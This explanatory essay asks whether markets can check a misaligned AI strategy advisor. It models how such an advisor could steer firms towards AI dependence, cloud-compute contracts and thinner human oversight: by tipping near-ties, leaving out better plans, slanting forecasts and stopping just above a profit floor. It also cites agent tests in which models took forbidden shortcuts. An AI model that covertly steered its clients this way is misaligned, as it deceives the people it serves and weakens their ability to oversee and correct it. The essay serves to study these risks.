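# Can markets catch a misaligned AI advisor whose strategies make money?

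## What is market discipline, and why would anyone rely on it to check an AI advisor?

An AI advisor is a system that executives or directors consult on company strategy, while humans formally make the decisions. It is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. A chief executive might ask it whether to buy a competitor or close a factory, then follow or ignore the answer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) treats AI mainly as an "oracle" of this sort, and argues that it differs from older sources of outside advice because consulting it is private and costs almost nothing.

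An AI system with a vote in formal decisions is more than an advisor. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave a vote to an AI board member called SKAI in 2025, as Birchall reported in *Bots in the boardroom* (2026), and the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law. The agent at Lloyds Banking Group, which executives and directors reportedly use for agenda planning and analysis before high-level meetings, is closer to a typical AI advisor.

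Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those of the people it is meant to serve. A system has a "goal" in this sense if its outputs push towards the same kind of outcome across many situations, whether or not the system has any awareness. Such a goal can arise by accident, because training reinforces habits that score well, and these are not always the habits the developer wanted. Someone can also add one on purpose, such as a vendor that wants clients to buy more of its services. A misaligned advisor can still be competent, and much of its advice may be good.

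### How much do executives and boards use AI for strategy?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on executives' use of AI. It surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels that central banks run. In a typical working week, 28% of these executives did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The average was 1.5 hours.

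Ferreira and Li write that AI adoption by top executives increased by more than 50% in 2025, citing Yotzov and colleagues. That figure measures hours of use rather than adoption, and it covers only the British panel, the only one of the four with an earlier round of answers. Average use there rose from 0.9 hours a week in early 2025 to 1.4 hours around the turn of the year. These averages are rough, because respondents chose a band such as "1 to 5 hours a week" and the researchers then gave each band a value. The share of British executives who used AI at all rose from 55% to 75%, an increase of about 36%. Ferreira and Li also cite the same work for the claim that chief executives use AI more than their colleagues, which both the American and the British data support.

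Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025* reports heavier use, with 82% of senior leaders using AI weekly and 46% daily. A Wharton research group and a marketing consultancy ran that survey, which covered only companies with more than 1,000 employees. Company size probably explains some of the difference, because Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use in larger firms. A few minutes each morning would also count as daily use.

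Neither survey separates strategy from other personal uses of AI, so an executive who uses it for an hour a week may be tidying emails or planning a merger. Breakdowns by task are available for board members, but the samples are weaker. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a survey by the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) in early 2026, found that 75% of board members used AI somewhere in their board work, but only 19% did so weekly or more often. The most common uses were drafting communications (43%) and summarising board papers (40%); strategic scenario planning was less common (19%). The school recruited respondents through board associations and LinkedIn, which probably drew in people already interested in the subject.

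American figures are lower and less certain. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey, run with the Society for Corporate Governance, of company secretaries, in-house lawyers and similar staff. The sample includes 92 public companies. Among respondents at large companies, 12% (about four of 33) said the board had used AI for strategy in the past six months. None at mid-sized companies did. But 72% of public-company respondents did not know whether their board had used AI for strategy or any other oversight task, so the true rate could be much higher.

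Birchall offers anecdotes of more ambitious use. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, and a director at an acquisitive company asks it to argue against every deal. These stories came from the head of a firm that sells boardroom software, so they illustrate such use but don't show how common it is. The evidence suggests that use was common but shallow at the start of 2026, and that only a minority used AI for strategy. But British executives' hours using AI had grown by half in under a year, so use could rise further.

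### Six ways a market can punish bad advice

Market discipline is the pressure that customers, rivals, investors, lenders and bidders put on a firm through prices, sales, funding and takeovers. No one is in charge of it. Suppose the chief executive of a parcel company follows an AI advisor's poor recommendation to close a third of the depots.

When parcels start to arrive late, the online shops that ship with the company move to a rival. Customers respond to price and service. A shop manager comparing two carriers doesn't know how either chose its depots and has no reason to care.

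Shareholders can react before any parcel is late. A share is a claim on future profits, so its price falls once enough traders expect those profits to shrink. They base that expectation on earnings reports, management forecasts, analysts' notes and the news of the closures. Although the company loses no cash when its share price falls, executives' own shares are worth less, and the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum by issuing new shares.

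Banks and bondholders get back only their loan with interest, however well the company does, so they look at whether cash flow will cover the debt and what they could seize if it does not. If repayment looks less secure, they charge a higher rate on the next loan or refuse to lend. Many loan contracts also contain covenants, which are conditions such as a ceiling on debt relative to earnings. A breach lets the lender renegotiate or demand early repayment. Lenders would have little reason to object to a plan that lost shareholders a lot of money but left the debt safe.

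Activist investors read strategy more closely than most other outsiders do. An activist buys a stake, often only a few per cent, and then campaigns: a letter to the board, a public presentation, perhaps a rival list of candidates when shareholders elect directors. One might well attack the depot closures by name. But the stake pays off only if the shares rise afterwards, so what the activist looks for is a gap between the company's present value and its value under a different plan. (Some shareholders campaign on environmental or social grounds instead. They are asking a different question, and they count as a separate check.)

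A takeover involves larger sums. A bidder offers shareholders more than the market price, wins control, replaces the managers and reopens the depots. The bid makes sense only if the improvement is worth more than the premium, the fees and the risk of having misjudged the company, so mismanagement too mild to justify a bid can last for years.

The last channel is dismissal of the chief executive, which is often how outside pressure finally takes effect. The board of directors makes this decision, and it sees far more than any trader, including internal accounts, draft plans and the chief executive answering questions in person. Directors could ask where the depot plan came from, but they usually act on poor results or doubts about ability. Ferreira and Li's model of boards predicts that chief executives with access to AI will be dismissed less often.

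Almost all the information that triggers these channels is financial or soon has financial effects. Investors, lenders and bidders apply a profit test, judging a strategy only by the returns they expect it to bring to those who fund the firm. Customers do not apply this test, but when they leave, revenue falls, and everyone else watches revenue.

### The hope

There is a serious case for relying on market discipline to check an AI advisor, because a firm that follows bad advice should lose to firms that don't, even if no one inspects the AI. Economists have argued more generally since the 1950s that competition weeds out firms that do badly, whatever their managers believed they were doing.

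Market discipline is an appealing check on AI advisors because losses show up in the accounts, while a language model's dispositions are hard to establish. It also does not require anyone to diagnose the fault. An advisor may misread demand, flatter the chief executive, or steer the company towards some end of its own, but if the result is a loss, the penalty is the same. The people doing the checking have their own money at stake, and no regulator has to foresee the particular failure.

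Relying on markets to check an AI advisor would not be a new arrangement, because investors have never vetted everyone who advises a director. Larcker, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *When Directors Need Direction*, surveyed 79 corporate directors and found that 86% take advice from unpaid, informal advisors such as former colleagues and directors of other companies. They ask these advisors about big-picture questions, including strategy. Some of the advisors must have had interests of their own. Shareholders mostly could not have named them, and judged the company by its results.

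The precedent is weaker than it looks, however, because the market was never the only check on human advisors. Among the directors whom Larcker and colleagues surveyed, 71% had relied on informal advisors for more than ten years, and the researchers argue that trust from repeated dealings makes such advice credible. Directors could therefore also judge an advisor from long acquaintance, which nobody has with a newly released model.

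The hope that markets will check an AI advisor is still broadly right when its advice loses money. An advisor that kept steering its clients into losses to serve a private goal would make them poorer and would probably end up with fewer of them. This check requires that some rivals follow different advice and that the losses arrive before the damage is done, but those are familiar limits on competition and have little to do with AI.

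### The argument against it

The problem comes from strategies that do not lose money. Here, a company strategy is "AI-serving" if it advances the advisor's own goals, regardless of its effect on profit.

1. Markets apply a profit test. They penalise strategies that lose money for those who fund the firm, and not strategies that serve someone else's ends.
2. Some AI-serving strategies pass the profit test.
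3. An AI advisor can bring about the adoption of such strategies, even though humans keep the formal decision.
4. No other check reliably catches them.

Conclusion: a misaligned AI advisor can steer a firm towards its own goals, and neither the market nor anything else will reliably stop it.

The conclusion concerns only what would happen if an advisor were misaligned, so someone could accept all four premises and still believe that every advisor now on sale is harmless. It also leaves open how much damage AI-serving strategies do, and some might hurt no one.

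The first two premises are enough to defeat the hope as stated, because if a strategy can pass the profit test and still serve the advisor, passing the test is no evidence about whom the strategy serves. Suppose the parcel company hands route planning to an AI system, saves money, and lets its human planners go. Customers are content and the shares rise. If the advisor's goal was to make companies unable to do without AI, it has made progress, and nothing has happened that would trigger any of the six channels. Rejecting premise 2 would require showing that strategies of this kind always harm the firm in a way that investors can detect.

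Premise 3 turns a possibility into a practical worry, and the survey evidence for it is mixed. Using AI for an hour or two a week does not sound like control of a company, and NHH found that every type of board member had little comfort with AI as a decision-maker. But premise 3 does not require the AI to decide anything. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) describes a strategy team that uses AI to analyse a new market and receives a short list of directions. By the time the leaders meet, they are evaluating those options and no longer asking what the options should be. A person can test three options rigorously and never ask whether they were the right three. This is an opinion piece with an invented example, so it shows only that AI can influence decisions this way. That influence remains possible even if a board refuses to let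 AI make decisions.

Premise 4 is the broadest claim and the easiest to attack, because one dependable check would refute it. Candidates include regulators, courts, auditors, employees, a second AI advisor from another maker, and the developer's own testing. Companies have few internal checks so far. More than four in five board members in NHH's survey work without formal organisational guidelines on AI, and 51% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey have no policy, guidance or governance practice on directors' use of AI. The rules American boards do have mostly cover confidentiality and acceptable tools. Only 8% of the public companies expect a human to review AI output or check its sources and accuracy, and an accuracy check would not catch advice that is accurate but slanted.

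## Why can a profit test miss whose goals a strategy serves?

The idea that competition weeds out badly run firms has always been about which firms survive, whatever their motives. The economist Alchian (1950) gave it an influential form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, while questioning the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. He thought this assumption made little sense as a guide to action, because nobody can foresee the results of business decisions well enough to know which will earn the most. He proposed to explain which firms exist by what allows them to survive, without considering their reasoning.

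Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. They had no foresight, though an onlooker might credit them with it. Firms likewise survive if they make a profit, and "it does not matter through what process of reasoning or motivation" they made it. A traveller would also keep moving if a passenger had suggested the right road for his own reasons, such as visiting a cousin who lives along it.

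Two details of Alchian's account matter for an AI advisor. First, a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones, and it has to beat only its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins the prize even if everyone loafs. Second, markets can select only among strategies that some firm has tried, so a better strategy that nobody attempts doesn't affect which firms survive.

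Other economists soon drew the stronger conclusion that if firms earning less than the best available returns keep losing resources to firms that earn them, the survivors will behave as if they had maximised returns. A misaligned advisor would then have very little room to pursue its own goals. But it could still do so when two strategies are equally profitable, or when the most profitable strategy happens to serve those goals.

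Alchian wrote little about who inside a firm wants what. Jensen and Meckling (1976) took up that question in *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. An agent with their own goals will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can pay for monitoring, and the agent can pay to give guarantees, but the agent's decisions will usually still differ somewhat from those that would serve the principal best. Jensen and Meckling call the value lost through this difference the "residual loss". Their agents are human managers, and an AI advisor signs no contract, but relying on judgement shaped by other goals poses the same problem.

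Private benefits of control are gains that whoever controls a firm enjoys and does not share with its other owners. Jensen and Meckling's examples include a well-appointed office, purchases from friends and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". Jensen and Meckling count the cost of each item net of what it contributes to the business, so some of these gains cost the other owners nothing. A pleasant office helps to win clients, for example, so up to a point the firm would pay for it even if the manager didn't care about offices. Only what the manager takes beyond that point lowers the firm's value.

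Managers who own shares also lose some of their own money when they spend the firm's on themselves. A manager who owns 95% of a firm will keep doing so until another dollar spent brings only as much satisfaction as 95 cents in their own pocket. An AI advisor owns no shares, so if its goals have nothing to do with profit, a loss to the firm affects those goals only when someone notices and stops taking its advice.

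### A small model

Write P(s) for the profit that a strategy s should bring on average, and V(s) for how far that strategy advances the advisor's own goals. A loyal advisor recommends the strategy with the highest P. A misaligned one solves a different problem:

*choose s to maximise V(s), subject to P(s) ≥ F*

F is the lowest profit that provokes no objection. It depends partly on what rivals earn, because investors compare firms, and partly on what the client can verify, because an executive will reject a plan that looks worse than one they already have. The advisor has to meet the higher of these two standards.

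In the parcel company example, the company would choose a plan that earns 90 million euros a year without the advisor, while its rivals earn 92 million. The advisor's goal is to make companies depend on AI, and it has identified three other plans. Plan A redraws the delivery routes and keeps the human planners. Plan B redraws the routes and hands the planning to an AI system. Plan C rebuilds the whole company around AI at great expense.

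| Plan | Profit, P | Value to the advisor, V | Passes if rivals earn 92? | Passes if rivals earn 99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own | 90 | 0 | No | No |
| A | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 98 | 10 | Yes | No |
| C | 85 | 30 | No | No |

The advisor would gain most from C but recommends B, because C would leave the company well behind its rivals. With B, the company goes from 2 million behind its rivals to 6 million ahead. Shareholders and lenders are content, and a bidder seeking a badly run company will look for a different target. But B still has a shortfall, which is the profit lost by not choosing the most profitable strategy available. B earns 2 million less than plan A, and only the advisor knows that A exists.

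The shareholders are 8 million a year better off than they were without the advisor, so it would be odd to call them victims. Jensen and Meckling warn against calling an arrangement wasteful just because it falls short of one in which agents comply at no cost. If profit were all that mattered and the company could not find an equally able loyal advisor, it would be right to keep this one. Any more serious damage would come from whatever the advisor wants to do with the company's dependence on it.

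The advisor's room for choice is the gap between the best plan and the floor, here 100 − 92 = 8 million. If the rivals get advisors that are equally able but loyal, their profits rise as they find their own versions of plan A. When they earn 97 million, plan B still passes by 1 million. When they earn 99 million, plan B fails and only plan A is left. When they earn 100 million, the advisor can serve itself only in ways that don't reduce the company's profit.

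The room shrinks only if the rivals' advisors are loyal. Jensen and Meckling reject the common claim, for which they cite Milton Friedman, that competition eliminates agency costs. A firm will not lose out if its competitors all bear agency costs at least as high as its own. If every parcel company consulted the same misaligned advisor and adopted something like plan B, they would all earn 98 and none would stand out. Jensen and Meckling also quote the economist Oliver Williamson, who held the opposing view that persistent departures from profit maximisation lead to extinction where competitors are numerous and entry is easy. Williamson's mechanism needs at least some competitors that maximise profit, and whether competition between advisors would supply them is a separate question.

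Imitation could even spread the part of a plan that serves the AI. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms have in common, because they have no better guide to what works. The parcel company introduced its new routes and its AI planner together, so a rival that sees it pull ahead may well copy both, even though the routes earned the money and the planner cost 2 million.

The model has one more restraint. Investors look at a company's total profit, so the combined cost of the advisor's steering has to fit within the room of 8 million. If it steered five decisions at a cost of 2 million each, profit would fall from 100 million to 90 million, below what the rivals earn. An advisor that wanted to keep its influence would have to limit its steering to the decisions that mattered most to it.

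### How much can the client verify?

A client can improve the worst-case outcome by checking the advisor's claims, but comparing them with known facts helps less than one might hope. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) show this in *Friend or Foe* with a decision about medical treatment. The designer, their term for the person who consults the AI, knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The designer gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, but doesn't know how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The designer scores 1 for each patient treated correctly, −1 for each treated wrongly, and 0 for each left untreated.

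Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. If an honest AI reports this, the designer treats that group, and the average payoff is 0.4. A dishonest AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, for an average payoff of −0.6. Without an AI, the designer's best choice would have been to treat no one, for a payoff of 0.

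Fudenberg and Liang model a worst case, in which the misaligned AI knows the truth and wants the exact opposite of what the designer wants. An advisor recommending plan B would have much less to hide, but it would benefit from the same weakness. An executive can confirm that a forecast fits last year's accounts without learning whether it is the best forecast the advisor could give.

Fudenberg and Liang's designer can limit the damage by limiting what the AI sees. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. The same restriction limits how much an honest AI can help. A company could likewise consult AI only on minor questions, but it would lose most of what it hoped to gain on major ones.

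### What if the advisor also cares about profit?

So far the advisor has treated profit only as a floor to meet. Training might instead produce an advisor that values both its client's success and a goal of its own. Suppose it maximises P(s) + wV(s), where w is the weight on its own goal. Plan A then scores 100 whatever w is. Plan B scores 98 + 10w, which overtakes A once w exceeds 0.2. Plan C scores 85 + 30w, which overtakes B once w exceeds 0.65, although the floor still rules it out. An advisor with a weight of 0.1 would therefore recommend A even though it is misaligned.

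Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a similar threshold in a model of a whole economy, where AI agents run operations rather than give advice. Each agent values both its firm's profit and its own score on an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the job, and divides the firm's computing capacity between that task and useful work. If the agents give the score a low enough weight, they divert no capacity to the task.

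Prices strengthen this restraint in Pinter's model. When agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it. But diversion also raises the risk of a common loss that destroys much of the firms' income and leaves the agents' scores intact. As that loss becomes more likely, an agent gains less from useful work. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy could settle with the agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of AI capacity.

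Pinter also asked frontier AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply little diversion for now, though AI systems are an awkward source for this estimate. The larger limitation here is that in Pinter's model, every unit of diverted capacity reduces the firm's profit, and prices respond to that loss. The model doesn't cover a strategy that serves the AI's goals without reducing profit.

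### When the AI-serving plan is also the most profitable

Suppose plan B earned 101 instead of 98. A loyal advisor told to maximise profit would then also recommend B. With either advisor, the company would hand its planning to an AI system and let its planners go, so misalignment would not have changed the decision. If the result is harmful, the harm comes from the profit goal, and aligning the advisor more closely with that goal would not prevent it.

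This objection is right, and it removes some of the argument's most alarming evidence. Companies would replace staff with AI wherever that paid, even if every advisor were loyal. A list of profitable moves that would also suit an AI system is therefore not, by itself, evidence that misaligned advisors are dangerous. Pinter, crediting Korinek and Balwit, distinguishes aligning an AI with its operator from aligning it with society. A loyal profit-maximising advisor can satisfy its operator and still harm others, but that problem long predates AI.

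The objection does assume that the client wants only profit. Jensen and Meckling's owner-managers also care about charity and friendly relations with employees, among other things, and one who owns the whole firm is free to pay for them. Suppose the parcel company's owners would give up 3 million a year to keep people who can run the network by hand. A loyal advisor that knew this would recommend A at 100 over B at 101, and a good one would ask what the owners wanted. A misaligned advisor has good reason to compare the strategies on profit alone, and here that test favours the disloyal advice.

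The objection also considers each decision separately. Suppose the advisor tips a close decision towards B this year, and the planners leave. By next year, hiring and training replacements would be expensive, so extending the AI system is by far the most profitable plan. Even a loyal advisor who arrived then would recommend it, so misalignment makes no difference to next year's decision. But the company would have faced a different choice if the advisor hadn't steered it this year.

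With these qualifications, the objection narrows the search for the advisor's own influence to cases where a loyal advisor of equal ability would have given different advice. The difference lies in how the advisor chooses between almost equally profitable options, when it accepts slightly less profit, and which options it finds or leaves out.

### Near-ties

Strategies are in a near-tie when their expected profits differ by less than anyone can estimate. Alchian argued that each action has a range of possible outcomes and that these ranges overlap, which suggests that near-ties should be common. Suppose the yearly results of plans A and B are independent and normally distributed, with means of 100 and 98 and a standard deviation of 10 each. B would then out-earn A in about 44% of years. An executive would need excellent forecasts to tell which plan was better, and the company would see the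 results of only the plan it chose.

Electricity planning illustrates how different two almost equally good plans can be. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, looked for the cheapest fully renewable power system for Europe and then for alternatives that cost slightly more. Letting the cost rise by 0.5% allowed a large range of investments. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) describes a version of the procedure, which starts from the least-cost system, limits extra spending, and then minimises or maximises one technology at a time, such as offshore wind or battery storage, within that limit.

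This is mathematically the same as the misaligned advisor's problem, except that it sets a maximum cost instead of a minimum profit. A planner with a private preference for one technology might be able to favor it heavily while raising costs by only half a percent. But Neumann and Brown found that keeping costs within 10% of the optimum seemed to require either onshore or offshore wind, together with some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid. A parcel company also has fewer possible combinations to choose from than the planner of a continent's power system. However, executives rarely have a model that prices every option, so they will find it harder to notice a slightly worse plan.

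Neumann and Brown explored the alternatives because some may have other attractions, such as public acceptance. Likewise, a loyal advisor would tell the client when options are similarly profitable and let the client choose on other grounds. A misaligned advisor can recommend the option it prefers and give a respectable reason, without misstating any figure or knowing more about profits than its client does.

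A long run of near-ties that all went the same way would look suspicious but would not establish what the advisor wants. *Choice via AI* (2026) analyses an advisor whose recommendations depend both on its preferences and on its interpretation of the situation, which the client cannot observe. Even recommendations that fit a consistent ranking do not reveal the advisor's own ranking, because it may have misread the options. An advisor that always favours AI planning may want companies to depend on AI, or may overrate how well AI plans. The paper shows that preferences and interpretation can be told apart under the strict condition that the AI recognises all the logical implications that hold and no others.

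### Small shortfalls

In the original example, strategy A earns 100 and strategy B earns 98. If the advisor can tell the difference, B has a small shortfall, and getting it adopted is harder than it would be in a near-tie. The advisor has to know something about profits that its client does not, and withhold it.

A board might respond by setting a stricter test than the market's. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a principal who can check the project an agent selects but cannot see which other projects the agent had. They started with merger control. Suppose a competition authority approves any merger that leaves firms and consumers better off in total. A firm with two acceptable mergers will propose the one that earns it more, even if the other would do more good overall. A stricter rule, which blocks any merger that hurts consumers, can push the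 firm towards the better one. Armstrong and Vickers apply the same reasoning inside companies and conclude that a chief executive should not generally approve every project that beats the cost of capital.

With the parcel company's numbers, a board that accepts anything above 92 gets B. A board that insists on 99 gets A, provided the advisor would rather have A adopted than see its advice rejected. But the board does not know whether A exists. If B were the best plan available, the stricter board would reject it and use its own plan at 90. Insisting on 99 gains the board 2 million if A exists and loses it 8 million if not, so it is worthwhile only if the board is more than 80% confident that a plan like A exists.

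More refined rules need information that the board lacks. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the standard a project must meet can depend on what the agent gains from it. Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, derive a rule for a principal who wants to limit the worst possible regret. The principal accepts a single proposal for certain if it is good enough, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that falls as the agent's gain rises. This rule would make sense for dealing with a salesman whose commission is public. A board that consults a misaligned AI advisor does not know V, and may not suspect that the advisor has its own goals.

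### Options found and left out

Plan B won in the example because nobody mentioned plan A. Testing the listed options more rigorously would not reveal the missing one, as with the World Economic Forum's strategy team.

Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations control agency problems by having some people initiate and carry out decisions while others ratify and monitor them. Companies that use an AI advisor seem to preserve this safeguard, because humans still ratify. But they can only accept or refuse what is proposed, so the safeguard offers little protection when a good plan is never proposed. It works better if other people in the company also produce plans, and it weakens as they leave that work to the advisor.

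The advisor may not even need to hide anything. Finding good strategies takes effort, and an advisor that searches harder among strategies that suit it will find more good ones of that kind. It may never look closely enough at the human planners to discover plan A. If the chief executive asks whether B is the best plan it knows, it can truthfully say yes. Comparing its advice with what it knew would reveal no shortfall. To detect the missing 2 million, someone would have to compare the advice with what an equally able, loyal advisor would have found.

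Stricter approval rules can make the search problem worse. In a second version of Armstrong and Vickers's model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into looking for projects. The principal may then do best to permit some projects that are bad for it, because an agent who expects too many refusals will search less. Searching may take an AI little enough effort to weaken this effect, but the AI could still look in the wrong places.

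Market selection cannot correct the omission while every firm overlooks the same plan because, as Alchian stressed, success comes from the actions that firms actually try. No company's accounts show the missing 2 million until a rival tries plan A and earns 100 million. Other firms can then see that a better plan than B exists.

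## What profitable moves could also serve an AI advisor's own goals?

In the parcel company example, the advisor's goal was to make companies depend on AI. A real misaligned advisor might have a different goal, and its client would not know what it was. But the goal may matter less than it seems, because very different goals can favour the same means.

### Why different goals favour the same means

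Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess, and a reason to acquire more energy and matter, because they would help it play more.

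Some intermediate aims improve the chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom (2012) calls this instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*, and his examples include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources. Computing power is an obvious resource for an AI, which could use it to run faster and for longer. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns because not filing would interfere with their other plans, and an AI could seek compute for the same kind of reason.

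A client's dependence on AI would help protect an advisor from being replaced, compute would be a resource for it, and weak oversight would leave fewer people able to interrupt it or correct its goals. An advisor whose vendor has given it the goal of selling more services doesn't need this reasoning to favor long contracts and heavy use, because they are already part of its goal.

Philosophers have raised serious doubts about instrumental convergence. One is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help with many plans, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. Similarly, gathering resources first would delay an AI that wants only to deliver milk quickly. Gallow also finds that a rational AI with randomly selected desires would lean towards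 leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and having more choices later, but finds no general lean towards survival or resources.

Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents have several goals at once. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter. Fears of catastrophe depend on the claim that AI systems would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish this.

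The argument about advisors requires a much weaker assumption. Recommending a profitable software contract is more like wanting a monthly salary, which Thorstad happily admits to, than like robbing a bank. The advisor also gives up very little by recommending the contract, because it has to recommend something anyway.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power unless one knows what the agent ultimately wants. The claim also predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which an advisor to a parcel company does not have. Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends into the future. An advisor that only wants to please the person in the current conversation would flatter them and have no reason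 to seek next year's contract. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to examine certain moves first, but a board can't use it to predict what its own advisor will recommend.

Tests of AI agents have found little power-seeking so far. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven models routine work on a Linux computer and estimated that they sought unneeded power in 0 to 5% of cases, depending on the model. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one task, the shortcut was running a job on scarce chips through someone else's privileged account. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage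 points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. Both tests measured whether agents overstepped their task or its rules. An advisor that recommends buying more compute does neither, so these low rates are weak evidence about slanted advice.

### Deepening AI dependence

Companies often have good business reasons to hand work to AI. An AI planner works at night and can serve a new depot at little extra cost. It becomes more useful as the company connects it to orders, payroll and vehicle maintenance. The supplier may also offer a discount for a long contract.

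Each of these steps also makes the system harder to remove. This helps an advisor that wants AI in general to spread, or one whose developer also supplies the planner. It helps less if the advisor cares only about its own survival and the planner comes from an unrelated company.

Economists call the expense of moving to another supplier a switching cost. Suppose changing planning systems would cost the parcel company 6 million euros for transferring data, reconnecting other software, retraining staff and running both systems side by side for a month. When a three-year contract comes up for renewal, the current supplier can charge up to 2 million euros a year more than an equally good rival before the company would save money by leaving. A company that foresees this can bargain for a price cap before it signs the first contract.

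The loss of in-house skill is harder to cover in a contract. The planners know which roads flood and which customers close early, but they have written little of it down. Once they leave, the company cannot return to manual planning at short notice, and it has nobody who can tell whether the AI's routes are good.

Dependence stops being good for shareholders when the savings no longer cover these risks. Suppose a small team of planners costs 1 million a year to keep, and a serious failure of the AI system would cost 30 million without them and 5 million with them. The team pays for itself if the chance of such a failure is above 4% a year. If honest estimates run from 1% to 10%, keeping the team and dropping it are about equally defensible, and a misaligned advisor can recommend whichever serves its own goals.

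A loyal advisor would show the board the 4% figure and explain how uncertain the estimate is. It would also price three protections: exit terms that let the company take its data to another supplier in a usable form, a second supplier that already plans some of the routes, and retained staff who run a depot by hand for a week each year. Some companies would reasonably decline to pay for all this, especially those that could easily replace the system.

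### How people can lose control without a scheming AI

Companies could become dependent on AI even if no advisor wanted them to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies serve people partly because people steer them, for example through boycotts and strikes, and partly because economies need human work. Roughly 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. Workers spend their earnings on what they want, so production follows their wishes without anyone planning it. If AI does the work instead, production will follow their wishes less closely.

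Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures on firms to replace people with AI. A firm that lets AI make decisions can act faster than one that insists on close human oversight, and may take its business. Investors prefer firms that can expand by copying software over firms that must train people for years. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Finally, firms stop training people for work they expect to automate, and people stop learning it, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary, even if the original forecast was too optimistic.

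All of this could happen without any AI deceiving anyone or seeking power. Each system could do exactly what its operator asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage, closer to the advisor case. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams work more efficiently, they could displace people who work alone, even if their output reflects human values less well.

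Firms might keep replacing workers even after they saw where this was leading. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why, using a model in which laid-off workers are also customers. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings in wages, but its rivals bear most of the lost spending. If ten similar firms share a market, each might bear only about a tenth of the loss it causes. Automating is profitable whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back would not last. Stronger competition makes the problem worse.

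These arguments are about where incentives lead and don't measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is reasonable for predictions about whole civilisations, but a single company can replace its planners with a system already on sale, without further progress in AI.

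*Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons to doubt that markets would stop a drift towards AI dependence, but it only partly supports the argument about advisors. If the parcel company was going to automate its planning anyway, the advisor mostly influences how soon the company does so and how easily it could reverse the change.

### Acquiring compute

A parcel company is unlikely to build a data centre. It would more probably sign a multi-year contract for cloud capacity, in return for a lower price and guaranteed access when demand is high.

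Suppose the most capacity a company could need would cost 10 million euros a year at pay-as-you-go prices, or 6 million if the company commits to paying for all of it, used or not. The commitment benefits shareholders if the company uses more than 60% of the capacity. At 70% it saves 1 million a year, and at 45% it loses 1.5 million. An advisor that wanted the commitment would only need to choose a high forecast of usage within the plausible range.

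Buying too much capacity also tends to be hard to spot afterwards. Once the company has paid for the idle capacity, every new AI project looks almost free. Managers then find uses for it, and reported utilisation rises even if the projects are worth little.

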